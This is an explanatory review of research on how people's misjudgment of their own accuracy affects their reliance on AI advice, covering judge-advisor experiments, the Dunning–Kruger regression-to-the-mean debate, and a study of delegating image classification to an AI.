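# Misjudging one's own accuracy as a cause of too much or too little reliance on AI advice

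## How a wrong view of one's own accuracy can lead to wrong use of AI advice

When people take advice from an AI system, its answer often differs from their own. A radiologist may suspect a fracture where the software detects none, or a student may pick option B on a logic question where a chatbot picks D. To choose well between the two answers, people need to know roughly how accurate the AI is and how accurate they are themselves. Many people misjudge their own accuracy. The best-known example is the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers on a test overestimate their scores the most, while top scorers overestimate theirs only a little or underestimate them.

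Researchers have hypothesized that people who overrate their own accuracy will reject AI advice that is better than their own answers, and that people who underrate it will accept advice that is worse. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reported the first pattern among 249 people who answered logic questions. The hypothesis combines three claims that each need their own evidence: people misjudge their accuracy, those who do so use AI advice poorly, and the misjudgment is the cause. People can misjudge themselves badly and still use advice sensibly. Even when misjudgment and poor use of AI occur together, something else, such as low skill at the task, may cause both.

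### The two-step experiment

In most laboratory studies of the subject, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI when, and only when, it is right, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure. In the experiment by He and colleagues, for instance, participants read a short argument, chose one of four options, saw which option the AI recommended and could then switch. The researchers set the advice to be right on four of every six questions.

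Unaided accuracy is the share of answers a person gets right before seeing any AI advice. Researchers also ask participants to judge their own performance. A self-assessment is a person's estimate of their overall score on a set of tasks, either as a number correct or as a rank among other people. Confidence is the stated probability that one particular answer is right. Someone can expect to get 60 of 100 questions right and still be 95% confident about question 12. Overestimation and underestimation mean a self-assessment above or below the person's actual score. It matters whether that is their unaided score or their score with AI, because the two can differ greatly.

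*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer shows almost nothing about reliance, because the person may have ignored the AI altogether. The informative cases are disagreements in which one of the two is right, and these can end in four ways.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
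| wrong | right | right | good advice accepted |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | bad advice rejected |

Many studies turn these outcomes into two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people accept the AI's advice when they started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they reject the advice when they started right and the AI was wrong.

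Not all studies count over-reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis found three naming schemes in the literature. Under the one that earlier studies favoured, any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used such a measure. The choice of measure matters for a hypothesis about people's skill. Someone who ignores the AI completely, gets 55% right alone, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's will still be wrong on 45% of the questions where the AI is wrong, and so will have an over-reliance rate of 45%.

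### The decision rule and the price of breaking it

The hypothesis assumes that people follow whichever source they believe is more accurate. This idea predates present-day AI. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurization plant that they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. A statistical model based on the operators' trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual skill, and each operator's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of the automation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a relation in the same direction for single answers. In 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, higher confidence in the first answer went with lower odds of adopting the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would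 mean no relation). This second study had a small sample, and the analysis was done after the fact. Neither study shows that people always follow the source they believe is more accurate, but the assumption is a reasonable first approximation.

Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and people follow it only if they expect to get fewer than 70 right alone. An overestimator who would get 55 right alone but expects to get 80 keeps all their own answers, and so gets 15 fewer right than by following the AI. An underestimator who would get 85 right alone but expects to get 60 follows the AI on every question, and so gets 15 fewer right than by working alone.

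In both cases the loss equals the gap between the person's true accuracy and the AI's, however large the misjudgment. If the overestimator had believed 95 instead of 80, the loss would still be 15. Somebody who gets 55 questions right but believes they get 65 loses nothing, because 65 is still below the AI's 70 and under the rule they still follow the AI. A wrong self-assessment does harm only when it makes a person misjudge whether they or the AI is more accurate, so the hypothesis does not predict that losses rise steadily with the amount of overestimation.

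If the AI improves to 78 right, the overestimator, who still expects to get 80 right and still keeps every answer, now loses 23, while the underestimator loses only 7. The loss from overrating oneself therefore grows as the AI improves, while the loss from underrating oneself shrinks. But once the AI gets more than 80 right and the overestimator knows it, the overestimator defers despite the inflated self-assessment, and the loss disappears. Once the AI gets more than 85 right, the underestimator is correct to defer.

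### Why a correct overall self-assessment is not enough

A person who gets 55 out of 100 questions right, and knows it, will follow an AI that gets 70 right and finish with 70. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this figure, the better of person alone and AI alone, as the baseline that any real collaboration has to beat. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent, both are right on 38.5 questions, only the AI on 31.5, only the person on 16.5 and neither on 13.5. At least one of them is therefore right on 86.5 questions, which leaves room to improve on 70. Any gain over the AI alone has to come from the 16.5 questions that only the person gets right, and knowing one's overall accuracy doesn't help identify them.

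Calibration and discrimination are two properties of confidence that affect how well people use AI advice. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. A person who gets 55 of 100 questions right and reports 55% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If an AI is right 70% of the time, this person does best by taking all its answers, which gives 70 right. A second person also gets 55 right, but is 80% confident on half the questions, getting 40 of those 50 right, and 30% confident on the other half, getting 15 of those 50 right. This person is also perfectly calibrated, but can keep the 50 confident answers and take the AI's answers on the rest, for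 a total of 40 + 35 = 75, provided the AI does equally well on both halves.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule using only the overall accuracies of the person and the AI generally cannot beat both of them. In the paper's own analysis, any gain comes from each side's ability to catch the other's errors case by case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) held an AI's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Joint gains were larger when the separation was better.

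Guo and colleagues split the shortfall in participants' performance into two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but most of the loss came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, since a mistaken overall self-assessment should show up mainly as reliance loss. However, Bansal and colleagues had deliberately used an AI about as accurate as their participants, and when the two accuracies are close, relying entirely on the less accurate source lowers performance only slightly.

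The figure of 86.5 also depends on errors being independent, but real errors tend to overlap, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with the model GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. If errors were independent at those rates, people would be right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but the actual share was 8.9%. Confidence did not identify those questions. A scheme that sent each question to the person or the model according to their confidence reached 69.3%, 0.4 points better than the model alone.

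### What would show that self-misjudgment is the cause

A correlation between overestimation and poor use of AI can arise from the way researchers measure the two. After each batch of six questions, He and colleagues asked participants how many they had answered correctly after receiving AI advice, then subtracted the actual final score from the estimate. Two participants might each get two questions right alone and estimate a final score of four, while the AI gets four right. If one follows the AI throughout, that participant scores four and counts as accurate. If the other ignores it, that participant scores two and counts as overestimating by two, although the two differ only in their use of the advice. Such a correlation is built in, because the final score enters both the measure of overestimation and the measure of AI use.

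Advice can also change how accurate people think they are. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that receiving advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. To measure self-assessment independently of reliance, researchers therefore have to measure it before giving advice, or on separate questions that come without advice.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) built the experiment in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* around this requirement. They asked 732 people to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's estimate on half of the photographs. The researchers measured everyone's accuracy and calibration on the other half, which all participants judged without help. AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average,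 and among people with equal unaided accuracy, each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with a further gain of 1.4 points. As the hypothesis predicts, more confident participants did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident participants did relatively worse where it was wrong.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same analysis to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Martin computed each radiologist's accuracy and calibration from cases other than the one under study, so that a single bad reading could not both lower the radiologist's measured skill and inflate the apparent benefit of AI. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by 0.49 points more with AI, and the average improvement was 0.52 points. This result is less certain than the one from the photographs, and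 it is not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks.

Both studies remove the built-in correlation, but neither changed anyone's calibration, and Martin says the figures describe associations. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful, or better at reading an AI's percentages, and either trait could produce the same numbers. Caplin and colleagues could rule out intelligence as the explanation, because the result barely changed when they controlled for scores on a short intelligence test.

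The remaining step is an experiment that changes only self-assessment. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants their true unaided scores, without revealing any correct answers, and then give everyone the same advice on new questions. Self-assessment would be the cause if overestimators who were told their scores accepted more good advice, and underestimators who were told theirs accepted less bad advice, than similar participants who weren't told. Changing only self-assessment is hard because feedback that includes the right answers also teaches the task, and a practice round with the AI also shows people how often the AI fails.

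The main rival explanation is that people misjudge the AI rather than themselves. The decision rule compares a person's belief about their own accuracy with their belief about the AI's, and either can be wrong. A person who gets 55 questions right and knows it, but thinks the AI gets 50 when it gets 70, will keep every answer and lose 15, as the overestimator did. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See from before the current wave of AI, explained poor reliance largely by overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust, where it falls short.

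Participants' choices alone cannot show whether they misjudged their own accuracy or the AI's, so an experiment has to establish what they believe about the AI. Caplin and colleagues told theirs that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. This leaves less room for error about the AI, but participants still have to judge whether they are better than average themselves, and most people at every skill level think they are (the better-than-average effect). A plain figure, such as 70 right out of 100, removes the need for that judgment. Asking participants afterwards how many they think the AI got right would show whether they believed the figure.

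## The Dunning–Kruger experiments and the dispute over a statistical artifact

Self-misjudgment can explain poor use of AI only if people misjudge themselves systematically. The best-known evidence that they do is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave Cornell University students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they thought they had done. The students took the tests without help from a machine.

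### Four tests at Cornell

In the humour study, 65 students rated 30 jokes on a scale from 1 to 11, and they scored well if their ratings agreed with those professional comedians had given the same jokes. Each student then estimated their percentile rank among Cornell students in the ability to recognise what is funny, from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (exactly average) to 99 (the very top). The average estimate was 66.

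People can argue about jokes, so the other studies used questions with definite answers. Kruger and Dunning gave 45 students 20 logic questions from a law-school admission guide, and 84 students 20 questions on grammar. In the last study, 140 students attempted ten versions of a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. One version shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Students have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4. In these three studies, the students estimated their percentile on the test and the number of questions they had got right.

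Kruger and Dunning then split each group into quarters by actual score and averaged the estimates within each quarter.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Top quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Bottom quarter: actual and estimated score | Top quarter: actual and estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12, 58 | estimate below actual | not asked | not asked |
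| Logic | 45 | 12, 62 | 86, 68 | 9.6, 14.2 of 20 | 16.9, 14.0 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10, 61 | 89, 70 | 9.2, 12.9 of 20 | 16.4, 16.9 of 20 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13, 53 | 90, 79 | 0.3, 5.5 of 10 | 10, about 9 of 10 |

Across the studies, the bottom quarter overestimated their percentile by about 50 points on average, and the other students by just over 6.

Percentiles make the errors look larger than scores do. The bottom quarter in the logic study overestimated their score by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percentage points, but overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points. An article in Fortune (2023) argued that the comparison with peers grossly exaggerates the low scorers' error. People can also get their rank wrong because they misjudge everyone else. On average, the logic students thought they had 13.3 questions right and actually had 12.9, yet they placed themselves at the 61st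 percentile. People who know how accurate an AI is can decide whether to rely on it by estimating their own score, without knowing their rank, and the errors in estimated scores are smaller.

### One skill for answering and for checking

Kruger and Dunning proposed that in many fields people need the same knowledge to find a right answer as to recognise one. A student who doesn't know a grammar rule breaks it and, for the same reason, doesn't notice the mistake. People usually pick the answer that seems best, so those who cannot see their errors assume they did well. This is the Dunning–Kruger account, which later authors often call the dual-burden account.

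Kruger and Dunning limited their account to tasks in which knowledge is most of the skill, and to people who know enough to produce an answer that looks right to them. It doesn't cover golf, where a player may know exactly how to hit the ball, hit it badly, and see that the shot was bad. Nor does it cover translating Slovenian proverbs, because people who have no idea where to begin don't overrate their ability. Kruger and Dunning explained top scorers differently, arguing that they underestimated their rank because they found the test easy and assumed that others did too.

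A follow-up to the grammar study tested both ideas. Four to six weeks later, students from the bottom and top quarters came back and graded five tests that other students had taken. The top quarter's grades correlated 0.66 on average with the true scores, and the bottom quarter's correlated 0.37. When both groups then rated themselves again, the top quarter, having seen how others did, raised their estimated rank, while the bottom quarter did not lower theirs.

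The card puzzles provided the more direct test. After the students had estimated their results, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of them a short lesson in testing such rules and the other half an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and estimated their original score again. Bottom-quarter students who had taken the lesson lowered their estimated score from 5.3 right to 1.0, and their estimated percentile from 51 to 32. Those without the lesson raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

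Because the lesson was randomly assigned, this is the best evidence in the paper, and it shows that the low scorers could see their errors once they knew how to solve the puzzles. It is less clear that this explains the original pattern, because a lesson in the right method works much like an answer key, which lets a person of any skill mark their own test. The puzzle is also unusual in that many people make the same wrong choice (A and 7 in the example), so a student can apply one mistaken rule ten times and feel sure each time.

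Kruger and Dunning added a statistical analysis in which skill at marking one's own answers accounted for the effect of the lesson on the bottom quarter's estimates. That result follows almost automatically from the two measures. These students had almost nothing right, so nearly every answer they marked as right was both a marking error and a point of overestimation. The trained students marked 9.3 answers correctly and estimated a score of 1.0, while the untrained students marked 3.5 correctly and estimated 6.3. Each pair adds up to about ten, as one would expect if one measure were just ten minus the other.

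### How unconnected guesses produce the same picture

The main objection to the account is regression to the mean. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) explain it with height and weight in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. Among 100 people, the 25 shortest are not exactly the 25 lightest, so on average the shortest rank higher for weight than for height. The imperfect relation between the two measures is enough to explain this difference.

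Now suppose students have no idea how they did and write down percentiles at random. The guesses average 50 in every quarter. The bottom quarter's true percentiles run from 0 to 25 and average 12.5, so these students overestimate by 37.5 points. The top quarter's true percentiles average 87.5, so those students underestimate by 37.5 points.

Kruger and Dunning considered this in 1999 but objected that regression alone would make the errors at the two ends equal, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as their top quarter. But the better-than-average effect makes the errors unequal. If the random guesses average 66, as the estimates did in the humour study, the bottom quarter overestimates by 53.5 points and the top quarter underestimates by only 21.5. Real students also have some idea of how they did, so the last column of the table lets the average guess rise by a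 quarter of a point for each point of actual percentile.

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Random guesses averaging 50 (error) | Random guesses averaging 66 (error) | Guesses averaging 66 that weakly follow skill (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 50 (+37.5) | 66 (+53.5) | 56.6 (+44.1) |
| Second | 37.5 | 50 (+12.5) | 66 (+28.5) | 62.9 (+25.4) |
| Third | 62.5 | 50 (−12.5) | 66 (+3.5) | 69.1 (+6.6) |
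| Top | 87.5 | 50 (−37.5) | 66 (−21.5) | 75.4 (−12.1) |

In general, let *m* be the average guess, *x* a person's actual percentile, and *b* the slope, meaning how much the average guess rises per point of actual percentile. Then the average overestimation at *x* is

(*m* − 50) + (1 − *b*) × (50 − *x*).

The first term is the better-than-average effect, which is the same for everyone. The second is regression, which falls steadily as *x* rises whenever *b* is below 1. The formula does not assume that low scorers are worse judges of themselves than high scorers.

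The slope of 0.25 in the table comes from the humour study. Kruger and Dunning reported a correlation of 0.39 between estimated and actual ability, and their test statistics imply that the estimates had a standard deviation of about 18.4 points, compared with 28.9 for percentiles. This gives a slope of about 0.39 × 18.4 / 28.9, or 0.25. A straight line with this slope predicts an average estimate of 57 for the bottom quarter, and the students' actual average estimate was 58. That quarter had only 16 students, so the data cannot rule out an extra deficit worth several points, but one is not needed to explain the result.

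The same argument works for correlations. Let *S* be a person's estimate and *X* their score, suppose the two are unrelated, and give both the variance *v*. Overestimation is *S* − *X*. Its covariance with *X* is the covariance of *S* and *X*, which is 0, minus the variance of *X*, which makes −*v*. Its variance is 2*v*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

−*v* / (√(2*v*) × √*v*) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

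A researcher who plotted overestimation against score would thus find a strong negative correlation in pure noise, because *X* enters both quantities. If *S* and *X* have correlation *r*, the correlation between overestimation and score becomes −√((1 − *r*)/2), which is −0.5 when *r* is 0.5. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022), published by Economics from the Top Down, gives a popular version of this kind of reasoning, although statisticians normally use "autocorrelation" for a series that correlates with its own past.

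The overestimation is real even when guesses are random. A student at the 12th percentile who writes down 66 at random is wrong by 54 points. But the random-guess example undermines the use of this pattern as evidence that low scorers are especially bad at judging themselves, because everyone in the example is equally bad at it.

However, some of the overestimation can be unreal for a different reason, which is that the test measured ability badly. Suppose a student who would normally get 12 of 20 questions right, and knows it, has a bad day and gets 9. The student lands near the bottom and appears to overestimate by 3. Researchers can remove this kind of error by using separate questions to sort people by skill, but that does not remove the error of people who really do not know how good they are. Both errors are called regression to the mean, and according to Replication Index, a blog about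 research methods in psychology, the shared name has caused a lot of confusion.

### Noisy tests, hard tests and rewards for accuracy

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller (Krueger is a different psychologist from Kruger) argued that regression plus the better-than-average effect explains the Dunning–Kruger pattern. They repeated the basic experiment and found that the errors at the top and bottom were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either effect. They also tested psychological variables that might connect low scores to overestimation, but none did. The study refutes the argument that lopsided errors rule out regression. It can't show that low scorers have no special deficit, since a better measure might have detected one.

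Krueger and Mueller had also argued that unreliable tests produced much of the pattern, and that it largely disappeared in their data after a correction. Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal. According to Dunning (2022), *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, that reply and later work found that the pattern stays robust when researchers reduce or remove the noise in the test. Bad luck on the day therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a poor grasp of one's own ability produces regression even with a perfect test.

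In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman varied how hard the task seemed. If everyone's estimate is noisy and drifts towards a common guess, low scorers will seem badly overconfident only when that guess is high. On a task that feels hard, people tend to think they did worse than others, which lowers the guess. With an average guess of 34 instead of 66 and the same slope, the formula predicts that the bottom quarter will overestimate by only 12 points and the top quarter will underestimate by 44. Burson and colleagues found this reversal in three studies with trivia questions and word games. On hard versions, such as quiz questions that demanded very precise answers, the worst performers judged their rank fairly well and the best greatly underestimated theirs.

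The result is a problem for the Dunning–Kruger account, which gives no reason why high scorers should become the worse judges. It does not rule out a smaller deficit hidden by the shifting guesses, and it mainly concerns estimates of rank. In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, objected that the 1999 tests had not been easy, since students got only 49% of the card puzzles and 66% of the grammar questions right. But Burson and colleagues' argument depends on how hard a test feels. The card-puzzle students thought they had 6.6 of ten right when they had 4.9, so the puzzles evidently felt easier than they were.

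Ehrlinger and colleagues then studied tasks outside the laboratory, starting with a psychology exam on which 124 students estimated their scores after finishing. The bottom quarter estimated 30.4 points out of 40 on average but scored 22.2. To correct for luck, the researchers used a second exam five weeks later to measure reliability. The students' ranks on the two exams correlated 0.52. The researchers then applied the standard correction, which divides the slope between estimated and actual performance by this reliability. It reduced the bottom quarter's overestimation from 8.4 points to 7.2, and the top quarter's underestimation from 1.7 to 0.2.

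At a college debating tournament where teams got no results until six rounds were over, the bottom quarter of debaters thought they had won nearly 59% of their matches but had won 22%. The researchers could correct for reliability only in the judges' marks, and doing so again changed the results little.

These studies show that the pattern also occurs outside the laboratory and that test luck explains only part of it. They are weaker evidence against Krueger and Mueller's wider argument. Based on the averages of the top and bottom quarters, the exam students' estimated percentile rose by about 0.17 points for each point of actual percentile. Dividing by 0.52 raises the slope to about 0.32, still far below the slope of 1 that accurate self-assessment would require. With the corrected slope, the formula still produces large overestimation at the bottom without any deficit specific to low scorers.

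In three further studies, Ehrlinger and colleagues tested whether low scorers knew they had done poorly but wouldn't admit it, by offering participants incentives to judge themselves accurately. The bottom quarter in each study still placed itself between the 59th and 64th percentiles, when its actual percentile was between 11 and 17. So unwillingness to admit a low score doesn't fully explain the overestimation.

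The wish to feel good about oneself may still play some part. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, had people do a task with visual puns and then led them to see it as more or less relevant to themselves. The pattern weakened when the task seemed less relevant. People had already finished the task by then, so its apparent relevance could not have affected how well they did. This wish can inflate people's estimates of themselves without their knowing it, and a reward for accuracy would not necessarily prevent that.

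### The search for a deficit peculiar to low scorers

By 2008 the two sides were partly failing to address each other's arguments, since a downward-sloping line of errors fits both explanations. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for patterns that would distinguish them. If regression and a general bias fully explain the errors, self-estimates plotted against test scores should follow a straight line, with equal scatter at every level. If low scorers are worse judges of themselves, the scatter should be wider at the low end, or the line should flatten there because estimates stop following ability.

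They ran one test for each feature, on a community sample of people who had estimated their own intelligence. The Glejser test checks whether people's distances from the fitted line, in either direction, shrink as ability rises. Quadratic regression checks whether a curve fits better than a straight line. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) write in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the two tests gave much less support for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had found.

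A critic, Hiller, recommended measuring self-assessed intelligence in percentiles. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), the reply, cites one study that had done so and largely failed to support the hypothesis under the curve test. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues applied both the quartile method and the newer tests to the creative thinking of 425 people in one study and 317 in another, and published the results as *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024). These findings count against a large deficit in self-assessment among the lowest performers. A small deficit would be hard to detect, because tests for curvature and uneven scatter need many participants.

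Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) had a large enough sample for that, with more than 3,500 people in each of two studies that repeated the 1999 logic and grammar tests. They compared Bayesian models of how people judge their own performance. In these models, a person starts with an expectation, picks up uncertain signs of whether each answer was right, and combines the two, giving weak signs little weight. Suppose, to simplify, that people expect to get 70 of 100 right and give the signs a weight of one quarter. If the signs point to 30 right, the estimate is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. If they point to 90, it is 75. Someone who reasons correctly from weak evidence will therefore overestimate after a bad performance and underestimate after a good one.

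The Dunning–Kruger account adds that low scorers have weaker evidence of how well they did than high scorers have. If the low scorer in the example gave that evidence a weight of one tenth instead of one quarter, they would guess 66 instead of 60. Jansen and colleagues found that a model with this difference between low and high scorers fitted the data better than one without it. Dunning counts this as support for the original account.

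McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reply that the improvement was slight and came from the extreme ends of the range, and that the two models looked the same when Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quartile. These readings are compatible. Jansen and colleagues' results make it hard to maintain that skill has no bearing on self-insight, but they also suggest that its influence accounts for a small part of the Dunning–Kruger graph. However, Jansen and colleagues inferred the difference in insight from the fit of a model and did not measure it directly.

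Magnus and Peresetsky tried to explain the effect without psychology. Their data came from 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their statistics grade, out of 100, halfway through the exam. A prediction within three points earned a bonus point. In the model, a prediction is the actual grade plus random error, limited to the range from 0 to 100. A student who will score 95 can guess 20 points too low but not 20 too high, so strong students underestimate on average and weak ones overestimate. Magnus and Peresetsky softened the two limits because no student actually predicts 0 or 100. They reported a near-perfect fit and concluded that the effect is an artifact that "does not reflect human nature".

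The limits of the scale must have some effect on people close to them, but the data make a weaker case than the conclusion suggests. The average grade was 40, and only 14% of grades were above 60, so few students were near the upper limit. The version of the model that closely matched the students' average predictions needed random errors with a standard deviation of 29.6 points, whereas the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13.0. Something other than the limits, most likely ordinary regression to the mean, must have produced much of the pattern.

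### Dots, puzzles and wrong rules

In early 2022 the two sides debated the evidence in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. McIntosh and Della Sala opened by arguing that most studies "double-dip" by using one test score both to sort people by ability and to measure how far off their estimates are, so bad luck on the test counts twice.

They also described their own experiment, which goes further than any correction. People pointed at dots that flashed up on a touchscreen. The less accurate ones overestimated their success more, as usual, and were worse at telling their hits from their misses. The researchers then gave bigger dots to the less accurate people and smaller dots to the more accurate, so that everyone hit about half the time. The less accurate people no longer overestimated more than the others, although they were still worse at telling hits from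 misses. This suggests that poor insight did not cause their overestimation in this task. The result may not carry over to reasoning, because pointing is a physical skill, and Kruger and Dunning had not meant their account to apply to skills of that kind.

Dunning's reply cited work that avoids double-dipping. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and compared the students' estimates with their scores on a new exam. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still present. Dunning also cited a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Thirty-six failed the test, and only three of them realised it before they saw a video of themselves. This would also happen if nearly all the students, good and bad, expected to pass.

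Dunning gives the example of compound interest. Asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% a year, some people confidently answer £200, because they add £5 for each year. The right answer is £265. People without a firm theory are more aware that they don't know. Dunning argues that the pattern is strongest where people hold such systematic misconceptions, which would make no sense if the pattern were a statistical artifact.

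McIntosh and Della Sala accepted the point about wrong rules but denied having called the pattern unreal. They said their claim was that statistical artifacts shape it so heavily that it provides no evidence for the account. They replied to Feld's result that separate tests remove only the regression caused by luck on a test. Height and weight, for example, show regression even when one measures both exactly.

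Later that year, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a reasoning version of the pointing study in *Skill and self-knowledge*, with the main analyses fixed in advance. They gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles with two possible answers. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. Participants then solved another 90, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each, and at the end estimated their rank and their score on those 90. Skill correlated −0.57 with overestimation of rank and −0.43 with overestimation of score, so the pattern appeared even though skill and overestimation were measured on separate puzzles.

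McIntosh and colleagues used the confidence ratings to measure how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Low scorers were worse at this, as the Dunning–Kruger account requires, and the measure correlated 0.66 with performance. But people who are nearly guessing have little information for judging which of their guesses are good. The researchers therefore also computed the share of the information behind people's answers that was reflected in their confidence. That share was not reliably related to performance, which suggests that low scorers had poorer information but used it about as well as anyone else.

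They were also less confident than the high scorers, and the weakest averaged about 2.3 out of 4. McIntosh and colleagues argue that 2.3 seems to be how people express being unsure, because the best performers gave much the same rating to the puzzles they got wrong. This answers the objection that people who barely beat guessing ought to choose the bottom of the confidence scale.

The final step was a path analysis, which splits a correlation into the routes that could produce it. For rank, the route from skill through performance had a strength of −0.69, and the routes through discrimination and confidence together came to +0.15. The −0.69 proves little, because overestimation is calculated by subtracting performance, which more or less guarantees a strong negative route. But if poor insight caused the overestimation, the combined strength of the routes through discrimination and confidence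 would have to be negative, and it was slightly positive.

The same 151 people also showed the asymmetry in both directions. They slightly overestimated their rank, at 58 on average, and low scorers were furthest off. They underestimated their score, at 62 on average when the true average was 78, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, and high scorers were furthest off. A general tendency to guess too high for ranks and too low for scores explains both results, while poor self-insight found only in low scorers explains only the first.

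### Real errors, and the question of who needs help

More recent work has examined what low scorers know about their own uncertainty. *Unskilled and unaware*, a 2024 paper on second-order judgments (how sure people are of their own score estimate), notes that a person can estimate their score badly and still be aware that it is a guess. It found, however, that low performers whose estimates were further off tended to be more sure of them. *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback*, from 2025, examines whether feedback corrects overestimation in monotonous, repetitive work rather than in quizzes and course exams. It presents the Dunning–Kruger account as something the 1999 experiments showed, so the critiques have evidently not convinced everyone.

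Both sides expect low scorers to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and both accept that individuals misjudge themselves, often badly. Dunning cites a course for more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. Such a student is equally wrong whether the expectation came from an uncertain guess or from an inability to see mistakes. The same is true of someone who overestimates their own accuracy and turns down a more accurate AI.

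Researchers still dispute whether low scorers have a further deficit of their own in judging their performance. Evidence since 2020 suggests that any such deficit is usually small, except on tasks where people confidently follow a wrong rule. On those tasks, it makes sense to find these people and teach them the right rule, as Kruger and Dunning did with the card puzzles. On other tasks, a programme only for low scorers would miss able people who underrate themselves, and when a task feels hard, their self-estimates can be further off than those of low scorers. If noise and a shared bias produce most of the misjudgment, everyone needs to find out their actual score. Help from an AI may also change who misjudges themselves, since the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared in one experiment with ChatGPT.

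## Image classification: people who cannot tell which tasks to hand to an AI

In the Dunning–Kruger experiments, students judged their score on a whole test, but someone who shares tasks with an AI has to judge, for each task, whether their own answer is likely to be right. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using two preregistered experiments with 902 people and 100 photographs. People who could hand photographs to an AI gained little from it, although the AI would have gained a great deal from handing photographs to them.

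### Four ways to sort 100 photographs

The photographs showed everyday objects and animals and came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used to train and test image classifiers. Participants chose one of ten classes for each photograph, and each class had a name and 13 example pictures. Some photographs are much harder to classify than others. For example, telling two breeds of dog apart is harder than telling a zebra from a lion. The AI was Inception v3, a neural network from Google that gives each class a score, roughly the estimated probability that the class is correct.

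The first experiment had 449 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 149 of them to work alone. Another 154 could also press a button to pass the photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and earned five cents for each correct classification, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

People here decide whether to hand over a photograph without seeing the AI's answer, so under-reliance and over-reliance differ slightly from those in the two-step experiments. Under-reliance here means keeping a photograph and getting it wrong when the AI would have got it right. Over-reliance means handing over a photograph that the AI gets wrong but the person would have got right.

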